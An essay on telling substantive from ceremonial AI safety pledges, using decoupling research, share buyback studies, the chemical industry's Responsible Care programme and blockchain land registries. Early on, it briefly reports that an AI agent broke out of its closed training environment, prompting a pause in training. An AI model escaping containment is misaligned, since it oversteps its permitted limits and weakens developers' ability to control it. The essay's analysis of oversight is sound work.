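# Telling Substantive AI Safety Commitments Apart from Ceremonial Ones

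## Why organizations adopt policies they do not carry out

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government about how it will develop, test, release or restrict AI systems. Some of these promises change what the organization does, while others win it approval from regulators, customers, staff or the press without changing its conduct much. Outsiders struggle to tell them apart because organizations publish their promises but keep most of the evidence about their conduct private. Sociologists have studied the same problem in schools, hospitals and large corporations since the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

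OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, illustrates the difficulty. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the two principles they proposed. The first is that AI labs should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a lab should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure.

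Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a 2026 commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. The wording partly supports him, since a limit that loosens with progress may never stop anyone, and Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But they also wrote that when an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment in September, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". An organization constrained by safety would act this way, but OpenAI is the only source for the cost, and the pause followed an accident and came before the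 pledge. The pause is therefore evidence of a general willingness to stop, but not of what this pledge will do.

A commitment is substantive if it changes decisions, including some that the organization would rather have made otherwise. It is ceremonial if it wins approval while decisions, budgets and routines stay the same. Both definitions depend on what the organization does after the announcement, so a closer reading of the post will not show which kind of commitment it is. On 30 November, there was no agreed limit that could have constrained any lab.

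### How policy and daily work come apart

The standard account of ceremonial policy comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Researchers kept finding organizations whose members broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and ran inspections too vague to control anything. Meyer and Rowan asked why formal organization kept spreading if organization charts and rule books did not coordinate the work.

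Meyer and Rowan trace these policies to pressures from outside the organization. Laws, professions, courts and public opinion shape ideas about what a responsible organization has, such as a personnel office, a safety department or a research unit. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas myths, meaning that people accept them as rational without anyone having to show that they work. Adopting the expected structures gives an organization legitimacy, which brings money, customers and some protection from blame. An organization that leaves them out looks negligent. Their plainest example is the No Smoking sign, which a building needs to avoid charges of negligence and, in the extreme case, closure by the state, whether or not anybody enforces the rule. Economic forecasts can also be useful even if nobody reads or believes them, because they reassure investors and let managers show that they followed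 prudent procedure when a plan fails.

Trouble starts when these structures meet the work. They cost money and time and add nothing to immediate output. Their general wording fits particular cases badly. Different audiences also want incompatible things, so the organization collects departments and programmes that contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan considered four ways out and thought each of them only partial. An organization can refuse the expected structures and lose support. It can follow them rigidly and cut off outside relations, until people notice that it cannot manage its dealings with the world. It can admit that the structures do not fit the work, which throws away the approval they were there to earn. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that the present arrangement is not good enough. (A pledge about future limits on AI carries some of that last risk, since it invites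 the question of what limits apply now.)

In this account, organizations instead keep both the structures and the work but loosen the connection between them. This is decoupling, a lasting gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does or achieves. Managers delegate the awkward activities to professionals, stop looking closely, and state goals in ways that make failure hard to detect. Hospitals, for example, undertake to treat patients but try to ignore the figures on how many they cure.

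This arrangement would not survive serious inspection, so organizations rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan called a logic of confidence and good faith. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs. Boards, accrediting agencies and governments take credentials and vague goals at face value. These outsiders are participants as much as victims, because inspecting someone suggests they may be incompetent or dishonest, which damages the confidence everyone relies on. Unavoidable inspections tend to become ceremonial too. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. People who have publicly committed themselves to keeping up appearances often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

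The article contains no new data. It sets out six propositions and suggests ways to test them, relying heavily on the examples of schools and hospitals, whose funding continues almost regardless of results. AI companies face more market pressure, and their customers can see for themselves whether a model writes working code. Meyer and Rowan accounted for such differences by placing organizations on a continuum, from producers whose output buyers can evaluate to institutions that survive because people have confidence in them. An AI lab is hard to place on this continuum because its product belongs near the first end and its safety work near the second.

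Meyer and Rowan predicted that organizations in the same field would come to look alike on paper while differing a good deal in practice, and this prediction does fit the AI industry. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, reviews earlier research and describes surprisingly strong convergence on fairness, safety, accountability, privacy and transparency across institutions and countries, with gaps between those principles and everyday work. If most companies publish roughly the same principles, an outsider can learn very little about any one company from them. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) extends Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, proposing that growing regulatory pressure multiplies ethics committees, audit procedures and reporting systems without a matching increase in control over what gets deployed, though this still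 needs testing.

### Two kinds of gap

Meyer and Rowan were mostly concerned with organizations that adopt rules and do not follow them. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) calls this policy–practice decoupling and argues that the focus on it had hidden a second problem that was by then more common. In this second problem, means–ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its stated purpose.

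An AI ethics team with no say over releases is an example of policy–practice decoupling. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study of AI companies under competitive pressure, describes a gap between companies' formal ethical structures and the influence those structures have in practice. It also discusses governance disputes and safety-related resignations in the industry. Resignations are suggestive evidence at best, because they show that people inside disagreed strongly enough to leave, but not which promise the company broke.

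Means–ends decoupling would occur if every lab adopted and kept to a limit stated in perplexity, OpenAI's proposed measure, but a model could become hard to control without its score crossing that limit. The labs would comply fully, and people would still lose control. This case is hypothetical, but there are real ones elsewhere. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews two decades of research and cites several, including the UK police service, which introduced part-time working but saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

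Jabbouri and colleagues also explained how a gap between policy and practice can turn into a gap between practice and goals. When monitoring increases, organizations that adopted a policy for show feel compelled to implement it, then discover that implementing it does not achieve the goal. Bromley and Powell listed the side effects: internal structures grow more complicated, reform never ends, and resources drift away from the organization's core goals. A safety team that spends most of its year documenting tests would fit this pattern. Jabbouri and colleagues said that policy–practice gaps have become less likely in modern organizations, but that depends on substantial outside monitoring, which it would be rash to assume for the internal work of AI labs.

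In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) objected to using the same name for policies that firms do not carry out and policies that do not work. Firms separate policy from practice to keep their legitimacy, and the remedy is an audience that watches and punishes them. Ineffective policies are a technical failure, and the remedy is better design. Much of the objection concerns the philosophical purity of institutional theory, which matters little here, but the practical part is right. Proof that a lab ran every test it promised shows that it carried out its policy, but not that the tests were effective.

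### Fields where results are hard to see

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, explained that means–ends decoupling is most common in opaque fields, where observers have difficulty identifying what organizations do, working out which policies cause which outcomes, and measuring the results. Wijen's example was voluntary sustainability standards, the rules behind labels on timber, fish and coffee. A shopper cannot tell from a piece of fruit whether the grower polluted a river. Even specialists' studies of these standards disagreed, with some finding a positive effect, some a modest one, and some no effect or even a negative correlation.

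AI safety is opaque in all three respects. Labs train and test their models in private, often on versions that outsiders cannot use. A year without a disaster is equally consistent with good safeguards, luck, or models too weak to cause one. And the gravest harms that safety policies aim to prevent have not happened yet, so there is no accident rate that a good policy could lower. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a sensible criterion but hard to measure.

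Opacity also helps cheats, but Wijen's main argument is that making them comply can widen the gap between a standard's means and its ends. Standard-setters can improve compliance by writing concrete, uniform rules, attaching strong incentives and circulating best practices. But a field is usually opaque because its causes are tangled and its cases differ, so uniform rules fit many situations badly and leave adopters little room for judgement. An AI rule could be too rigid or too vague. An inspector can easily verify that a lab ran a fixed list of named tests, but the list will become outdated as models change. A duty to maintain "adequate safeguards" can keep up with the danger, but it is very hard to establish that a lab has breached it.

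Wijen thought that designers could soften the trade-off by writing rules with the whole system in mind, getting adopters to take on the goals as their own, and allowing separate standards for particular niches. The argument is conceptual, illustrated with sustainability standards, and doesn't establish an empirical law about regulation. It still gives a reason for caution about commitments that are attractive mainly because they are easy to check.

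### Evasion and muddling through

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through*, tested whether every broken promise is a lie by studying 17 multinational corporations in seven industries. They matched firms in pairs and threes by industry, size and international reach. Each group included at least one firm that implemented its corporate social responsibility policies and at least one that did so poorly. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and unions.

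The firms' public commitments were almost indistinguishable. All 17 firms mentioned social benefit in their mission statements, published ethical codes and reported at least partly under a common international guideline. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme that does not certify whether its members keep its principles. The one firm that had not joined was among the good implementers. The groups differed internally in whether they set and tracked social targets, whether managers' appraisals depended on those targets, and whether the targets affected strategy and daily operations.

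Crilly and colleagues then looked for combinations of conditions that accompanied failure, and found two. In the first, outsiders could not easily see what the firm was doing, and its managers regarded social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. Three firms fitted this pattern, and the interviews pointed strongly to deliberate evasion. In all three, the unit in charge of social responsibility belonged to communications or corporate relations. In the second combination, outsiders wanted different things from the firm, and its managers also disagreed with one another. Three other firms fitted this pattern, with little sign of intent. Headquarters had adopted a policy, and regional offices or business units had each interpreted it differently. One campaigner who had visited a company's factories in China said that even the head office did not have enough information about conditions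 there.

The two combinations cover only a little over half of the decoupling in the sample (a coverage score of 0.58 out of 1). Crilly and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot establish causes. Because they chose firms for their contrasts, the sample also cannot show how common either pattern is, or what share of such promises companies keep. The study does establish that gaps that look identical can have different origins, so a gap alone is not enough to infer bad faith.

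AI labs are exposed to both patterns. Much of their conduct is easy to hide, and they answer to audiences with conflicting demands. OpenAI describes AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses", which will not always be compatible. A sincere safety researcher may work at an evasive company, a muddled one, or one that keeps its word, so the presence of such people does not show which kind a lab is. The executive in charge of compliance at one of the evasive firms, a mining company, wanted colleagues to take safety more seriously, but "because the bottom line is strictly financial, those concerns are out of scope". *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study of responsible AI in practice, describes people in a similar position, who had reached an ethical judgement but lacked the institutional conditions to act on it.

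Deliberate evasion and inconsistent interpretation are equally bad for someone who needs the promise to hold, but they call for different responses. Closer inspection should make evasion harder. It will help less when a company's divisions each interpret the policy their own way. That company needs an agreed purpose and a central body with the authority and budget to impose it.

A commitment can start as ceremonial and become substantive, so any assessment of one needs a date. One bank in the study had a mediocre record despite conditions that favoured implementation, but it had adopted its policy only in 2004, and later ratings suggested that it was improving. Haack and Schoeneborn pointed to research on "aspirational talk", in which a firm makes a public promise under pressure, critics hold it to that promise, and it slowly begins to do what it said.

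### The kinds of AI commitment

Four kinds of AI commitment matter most, and decoupling threatens each differently. Voluntary pledges, such as the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026, most resemble the Global Compact, since a company can sign without changing anything. Frontier safety frameworks are more specific. They are a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and for responding when a model reaches a danger threshold, and they sometimes include a promise to stop training or releasing a model. The company writes these rules and is the first to judge whether it has followed them. Laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, can bring outside penalties, but a government may neglect to enforce them, and rules precise enough to enforce are subject to Wijen's trade-off. Government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine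 the models themselves and could make the field less opaque. Meyer and Rowan's point about ceremonial inspection applies to them too, because an inspector who depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to accept its claims without checking them.

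## What other industries show about which promises are kept

AI safety commitments are too new for anyone to know how often companies keep them. But companies in other industries have made public promises for decades, and researchers have sometimes checked whether they kept them. Share buybacks are the easiest to check, because a company usually announces an amount and its later purchases can be measured against it. Promises to pollute less are more like AI safety commitments, since they restrain a company for the benefit of people outside it, but they are harder to check.

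### Buybacks that did not happen

A company that buys back its own shares returns cash to its shareholders, and investors usually welcome the news. Simkovic's *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* cites studies that put the average short-term rise in the share price after an announcement at about 3 percent. The board approves a written plan that sets a maximum number of shares or amount of money, but the plan sets no schedule and does not oblige the company to buy anything. Managers can therefore win investors' approval with the announcement and keep the cash in the company.

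Until 2004, US companies did not have to report how many of their own shares they bought back, so researchers estimated this from other figures. Stephens and Weisbach, whose results Simkovic summarizes, studied buyback announcements from 1981 to 1990. They estimated that after three years 43 percent of firms had bought less than their target, and 10 percent had bought less than 5 percent of it. Bhattacharya and Dittmar followed 2,297 firms that announced buybacks between 1985 and 1995 and found that 18 percent had bought nothing within four years. This figure is sometimes given as 27 percent, which includes the 9 percent of firms that dropped out of the financial database without having bought any shares. Some of those firms may have merged or failed before they had much chance to buy.

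So most companies bought back some shares, and a large minority bought less than they had announced. An authorization to buy is closer to an option than to a promise, and a company may find a better use for the money, so falling short is not necessarily dishonest. But some announcements were plainly for show. After the stock market crash of October 1987, many companies announced large buybacks and then reassured credit rating agencies that they did not intend to carry them out, according to work by Kracher and Johnson that Simkovic cites. Researchers usually leave that quarter out of their samples as unrepresentative, but it may be the most relevant one for judging promises that companies make during a crisis.

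### Which companies followed through

In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied why some companies carried out their share buyback plans and others did not. Their sample was 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991, when institutional investors such as pension funds were pressing managers to show that they answered to shareholders. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. On average, companies bought 9 percent of the shares available under a plan in each year it was open.

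Westphal and Zajac's main explanation was the chief executive's power over the board. They combined four measures of it: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, what share of the board had joined after the chief executive took office, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less of the stock they had announced plans to buy. Westphal and Zajac reasoned that managers prefer to keep spare cash under their own control, and that an independent board can make them give it up.

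A company was also less likely to follow through on a buyback if its directors sat on the boards of companies that had not completed theirs. The association was weaker when the companies were linked only indirectly, through the board of a bank or other financial institution. Both associations were stronger where the chief executive dominated the board, which fits the idea that directors tell their own companies what other firms got away with and powerful managers make use of it.

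A company's earlier unfinished buybacks predicted the next one in only one of the four statistical models, unless the chief executive was also powerful. Neglect of long-term incentive plans was a better predictor. Many of the same companies had adopted these plans, which were supposed to tie executives' pay to shareholders' returns, but no shares were ever granted under 54 percent of such plans. Companies that had neglected their incentive plans were more likely to neglect their buybacks in all four models. Westphal and Zajac suggested that firms may be wary of repeating the same empty gesture in case investors notice, although in separate work they found no evidence that investors had grown more sceptical of buyback announcements.

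All of these effects are small. The published coefficients imply that companies with a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average bought about 0.4 percentage points less in a year, compared with an average of 9. The figure was about 2 points lower for companies whose directly connected firms had bought nothing than for those whose connected firms had bought everything they announced. The design is also observational. Westphal and Zajac controlled for cash flow, debt, size and performance, and argued that surprises such as a price war or a new research project would not be correlated with board power. That is plausible for a lawsuit, for example, but less so for investment opportunities, because having many good ones may be what makes a company's chief executive powerful.

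The study also controlled for institutional investors, who had demanded the policies. Companies with more of these investors bought less of what they had announced, although this association faded in the fullest model. The researchers' explanation was that large shareholders, who cannot easily sell their shares, take comfort in the formal signs of good governance. People who ask for a promise may do very little to make sure the company keeps it.

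The signal from the study is whether anyone inside the organization can make its chief executive follow through, and it is worth asking whether the boards of AI labs can do this. A record of neglected promises, including promises on other subjects, is also informative. Neither signal should count for much without other evidence.

### What happened when companies had to report

From December 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required companies to state in their quarterly reports how many shares they had bought back each month, at what average price, and how much of the buyback plan remained. The rule did not oblige them to buy any shares. Simkovic used these reports to follow 365 buyback programmes announced in 2004 and compared them with Stephens and Weisbach's estimates for the 1980s. After 20 months, the average programme was 80.3 percent complete, up from 62.6 percent in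 the 1980s. The share of firms that had reached their full target rose from about 41 percent to about 60 percent.

Simkovic concluded that retroactive disclosure works, though he admitted the mechanism was unclear. He likened the rule to making poker players show their cards after each hand, which still allows a bluff but makes habitual bluffing more costly. The idea is reasonable, but comparing the two figures supports it less firmly than he claimed, because they come from different kinds of data.

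The later figure comes from companies' own reports of their purchases, but Stephens and Weisbach had to infer purchases from monthly falls in the number of shares outstanding. If a company bought a million shares and issued a million to employees in the same month, their estimate missed the purchase. Their method therefore tended to understate completion in the 1980s. They also found their announcements in the *Wall Street Journal*, whereas Simkovic used a commercial database that covers smaller firms. The later sample starts fourteen years after the earlier one ends. Companies also buy shares to supply employee stock option plans, and any growth in those plans over that time would have raised completion regardless of what the SEC did.

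Simkovic anticipated much of this. He noted that Bhattacharya and Dittmar used the same commercial database as he did, with a method that tends to overstate purchases, and still found less follow-through than Stephens and Weisbach. They also found that completion was falling over time, so a simple upward trend would not explain the jump. These are good answers to the objections about sampling and estimation, but his evidence is still a comparison between periods, without a control group of similar companies that were exempt from the rule in 2004.

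Missing data pose a further problem. Simkovic began with 510 announcements and dropped 91 because the companies' reports were unavailable or did not contain the required figures. (He dropped another 54 for harmless reasons, such as double counting.) If those 91 companies had bought nothing, average completion would have been about 64 percent, barely above the old estimate. That assumption is extreme, since some of the companies had probably merged or stopped filing. But companies that leave out a mandatory figure are not a random sample, and the true average was probably somewhat lower than 80.3 percent.

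The study does support preferring promises whose makers must regularly publish how much they have done, in the same units as the promise. Even under the new rule, the average programme was only about half complete after six months, so a critic who made a judgment then would have mistaken many slow companies for insincere ones.

### The chemical industry's promise to improve

Responsible Care, a programme of the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, is a closer parallel to today's AI safety commitments. The association launched it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

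The codes specified what companies had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to reduce its waste continually, but it chose by how much and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. These reports did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

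In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, and assembled records for 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

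Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their peers, were larger or better known, or worked in dirtier parts of the industry. Some of this is innocent, because a company with a poor record has the most to learn and a famous one has the most reputation to protect. But membership also helped hide poor performance by making good and bad performers look alike to outsiders. An investor who assumed that members were cleaner would have been wrong on average.

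Members also did not improve faster after joining. In the simpler models, members' firm-level emissions improved more slowly than non-members', by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. This test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it cannot show much either way. Overall, the data show no sign of a benefit and only weak evidence that the programme did harm.

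Meanwhile the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A member could have truthfully reported large reductions during its years in Responsible Care, but they would not have been evidence that the programme worked, because companies outside it were cutting their emissions too. After 1990 the non-members made cuts faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace.

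Gamper-Rabindran and Finger re-examined the question in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with more years of data and a stronger design. They criticized the earlier study's estimates of factory output, which relied on a figure that companies reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. They were more concerned that firms choose whether to join. Companies that struggle to reduce pollution might join to get help, or companies that were about to reduce it anyway might join to get the credit. Either would distort a simple comparison of members and non-members.

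Their solution relied on the fact that a firm joins as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately. Suppose local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes the company more likely to join. That pressure should have no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant then becomes cleaner, the programme is the likely cause. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution relative to output that they could attribute to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable plants, which would offset more than a year of the industry's average progress.

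This method assumes that a firm does not carry cleaner technology from one of its plants to another, and it uses the number of employees as a rough stand-in for output. In the raw averages, members improved faster than non-members. Their air pollution intensity fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. Members started out dirtier and had more room to improve, which is a good reason to adjust the figures, but the conclusion depends on that adjustment. Subject to that caveat, two teams using different methods failed to find the effect the programme was meant to produce.

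King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which a detailed study by Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. The institute also had little formal power over its members, but it could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and twice it gave the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not fully explain the institute's success. King and Lenox hypothesized, but could not test with their data, that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to punish a member and knowledgeable enough to know when to.

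Joining a voluntary scheme is almost no evidence that a company will keep its promises if members grade themselves and nobody can expel or fine them. Better evidence would be that signatories have improved more than similar companies that did not sign.

### Inspections, threats and poor records

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied promises made where a regulator could impose penalties. They looked at US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of them went on to comply better with the law.

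Facilities kept their commitments more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less often when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely than others to do what they had promised. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation works worst on the companies that most need reforming.

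The finding about threats is compatible with King and Lenox's call for more of them, because the threats come at different points. In Short and Toffel's study, the threat came before the promise and helped to extract it, so some facilities signed up mainly to relieve pressure from a regulator. King and Lenox wanted penalties for members that had already joined and then did nothing. A government could follow both pieces of advice by leaving companies free to decline a voluntary commitment and inspecting those that accept.

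This study is also observational, and regulators do not choose their targets at random. They tend to inspect where they expect trouble, and they threaten companies that have already given them reason to. Some of the apparent effect of a threat may therefore be due to whatever provoked it. For someone reading an announcement, the useful signals are continuing inspection, a decent compliance record and a commitment made without the threat of a sanction.

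### Who pays the auditor

The evidence so far is observational, but *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a customer.

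The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random instead of letting the factories pick them. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and in the second year added extra pay for accurate readings. A separate team revisited some of the factories to repeat the measurements. The remaining factories stayed under the old system.

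Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, but the repeat measurements often showed pollution well above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Better information led to cleaner factories, but here the regulator already had the power to punish those that broke the limits.

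Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence in this section. Its main weakness is that the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the fee arrangement and how much from the knowledge that someone might repeat the measurement. A smokestack reading is also easier to check than most claims about safety. The experiment supports asking who selects and pays auditors, including those who audit AI companies, and whether anyone checks their work.

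### When an empty promise becomes a real one

*The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) explains how a ceremonial promise can become substantive. Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. Like many schools, it had endorsed accountability for years while teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal arrived with a mandate to enforce it. Practice became tightly bound to a policy that people had long treated as a formality, a change Hallett called recoupling.

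The teachers called it "turmoil". They lost routines and autonomy they had relied on, and they resisted. So an old policy that nobody follows can still have consequences if a determined new manager decides to enforce it. The case also suggests that visible internal conflict can be a sign of implementation, because people rarely fight over a rule that changes nothing. But this is one school, and Hallett set out to explain how recoupling happens, not whether it improved the children's education.

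Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argued more generally that staff and critics can hold a company to a flattering description of itself. They also warned against punishing every gap between words and deeds, because a company that expects to be attacked for falling short will promise only what it has already done. Their argument explains how talk can lead to action, but it is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens.

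Westphal and Zajac interpreted their results as evidence that leaving a policy unimplemented can itself become a routine, which a company learns in one area and then applies in another. Time alone could therefore entrench either the promise or the habit of ignoring it.

The later history of Responsible Care suggests that companies are more likely to keep a promise when outsiders can check it. By 1998 industry leaders were publicly admitting that the programme's results had been disappointing, and it was moving towards outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal government report had credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. King is not a neutral judge of his own influence, but the account is plausible. The companies had made a specific public commitment,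 a federal register let outsiders measure their emissions, and two researchers published the comparison. Without the register, there would have been little evidence to embarrass the companies with.

Aspirational promises seem most likely to become firm commitments when critics can see the shortfall and someone inside the organization has both the authority and a reason to close it. This can still take a long time. Responsible Care began in 1989 but did not require its members to get third-party certification until 2002.

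## Blockchain land registries: pilots, announcements and working systems

A government's promise to put its land registry on a blockchain is easier to check than a chemical company's promise to pollute less, because buyers, banks and courts use the registry regularly and can find out whether it has changed. *Land Unchained?*, an article by the Oakland Institute, a research group critical of land privatization, listed projects in 28 countries in about 2020. It classed 17 as planning, five as pilots, four as large-scale and two as abandoned. More than half were still being planned, but many had started only in 2018 or 2019, so these numbers are not a failure rate.

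A land registry is the official record of who owns each piece of land. Buyers check it before paying, banks check it before lending, and courts check it when two people claim the same plot. Because they all rely on it, an official who can secretly edit it can take someone's house.

A blockchain is a list of entries, grouped into blocks and copied across many computers. Each block contains a hash of the one before, a short code calculated from its contents, so altering an old entry breaks the chain after it. Land registries usually publish a hash of each deed on the chain rather than the deed itself. If someone later changes the deed, its hash no longer matches the published one.

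A matching hash shows that a document has not changed since the registry published the hash, but not that the document was true. If a corrupt clerk enters the wrong owner, the blockchain preserves that entry. A blockchain also doesn't help people who have no title to record. The Oakland Institute estimates that 90 percent of rural land in sub-Saharan Africa has no formal documents. A court can also ignore the blockchain if the law gives force only to the government's database.

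Konashevych (2020), in *Constraints and Benefits of the Blockchain Use for Real Estate*, added a more basic objection. Government projects mostly use "permissioned" blockchains, where the operator decides who may write entries and can in principle rewrite them. He found no reason to prefer these to registries' existing databases. He makes this criticism as a supporter of the technology who favours public blockchains such as Bitcoin's.

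### From Honduras to Georgia

The Honduran project drew wide publicity but achieved almost nothing. In May 2015, SiliconANGLE's *Honduras to use Bitcoin Blockchain tech to run its land registry* (2015) reported that the government had announced a deal with Factom, a Texas blockchain company, and its partner Epigraph. But according to CoinDesk's *Blockchain Land Title Project 'Stalls' in Honduras*, Honduran officials had never publicly commented on the deal. Factom could show reporters some emails and a non-binding letter of intent, and said it planned to start in the city of La Ceiba. One of Factom's founders said that the press had "mangled" the company's message and that Honduran officials "preferred" to leave the story uncorrected. Its chief executive denied exploiting the confusion. By December the company was calling the project "stalled", and SiliconANGLE's *Factom’s Blockchain Land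 Registry Tool trial stalls* (2015) blamed Honduran politics.

Graglia and Mellon (2018), in *Blockchain and Property in 2018*, reconstructed what happened with help from Epigraph's founder, Matt Regan. He and Factom's president had travelled to Honduras at their own expense in January 2015, and the companies planned to run the pilot at cost. A corruption scandal then hit the Honduran president's party, followed by an election campaign. Officials rarely answered emails or joined calls, and those who did often could not make decisions. The work never got past organizational questions, and in 2016 the companies turned to other projects. Konashevych concluded that the project had never really started, so there were no titles to count and no new record for a court to consider. Regan was explaining the failure of his own project, but he also blamed the companies for working remotely and not raising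 money.

Ghana's projects hardly got further. A start-up called Bitland had been promising since 2014 to register land and ownership rights on a blockchain, in a country where custom governs about 80 percent of the land. Konashevych interviewed one of its founders and reported in 2020 that the company had never delivered on this promise. The Oakland Institute still classed Ghana's projects, which also involved IBM and a local firm called BenBen, as being in the planning stage. Neither Bitland nor BenBen had published results by 2019, and it is unclear whether anything has followed.

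Sweden's land registration authority, Lantmäteriet, built a blockchain system for property sales with the start-up ChromaWay, the telecoms company Telia, two banks and Kairos Future. Kairos Future's *The Land Registry in the block chain* (2017) describes the partnership. A first project ended in June 2016 and a second in March 2017. CoinDesk's *Sweden's Land Registry Demos Live Transaction on a Blockchain* reported that the partners demonstrated a property sale live in June 2018.

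The Swedish project did not get past a demonstration. Swedish law required physical signatures on the contract, an obstacle that ChromaWay's chief executive acknowledged in IBTimes UK's *ChromaWay progresses property blockchain with Swedish banks and land registry*. One of the two banks, SBAB, had no immediate plans to use the system, according to CoinDesk's *Sweden Moves to Next Stage With Blockchain Land Registry*. Lantmäteriet's own database remained the authoritative record of ownership. Konashevych wrote that after five years the project had produced only a laboratory prototype, not a working system.

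This was not necessarily a broken promise, because an organization that announces an experiment, runs it and stops has done what it said it would do. In Computer Weekly's *Sweden trials blockchain for land registry management*, Lantmäteriet's head of development said the authority wanted to explore whether blockchain was a next-generation technology for registries. England's registry was more explicit. According to Legal Futures' *Land Registry successfully transfers house using blockchain*, it transferred a house in Kent on a prototype blockchain, called this a "proof of concept" and had no plans to adopt the technology soon.

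### What Georgia's blockchain added

Georgia got much further than the others, but most of its success came before the blockchain. After the Rose Revolution of late 2003, a new government replaced the old state registries. A 2004 law set up the National Agency of Public Registry, which pays for itself through fees. The agency digitized its maps and ownership records, simplified its procedures and charged openly for fast service, which people used to get with bribes.

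*Anti-corruption reforms have been successful in Georgia* (2022), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, cites survey figures from a World Bank report. In 2004, 97 percent of respondents considered the Civil Registry the most corrupt agency in the country, and two years later 97 percent considered it free of corruption. The matching percentages are suspiciously neat, and they are only indirect evidence about land because the Civil Registry handles births and passports. But the land registry went through similar reforms, and the change came a decade before anyone in Georgia put a land title on a blockchain.

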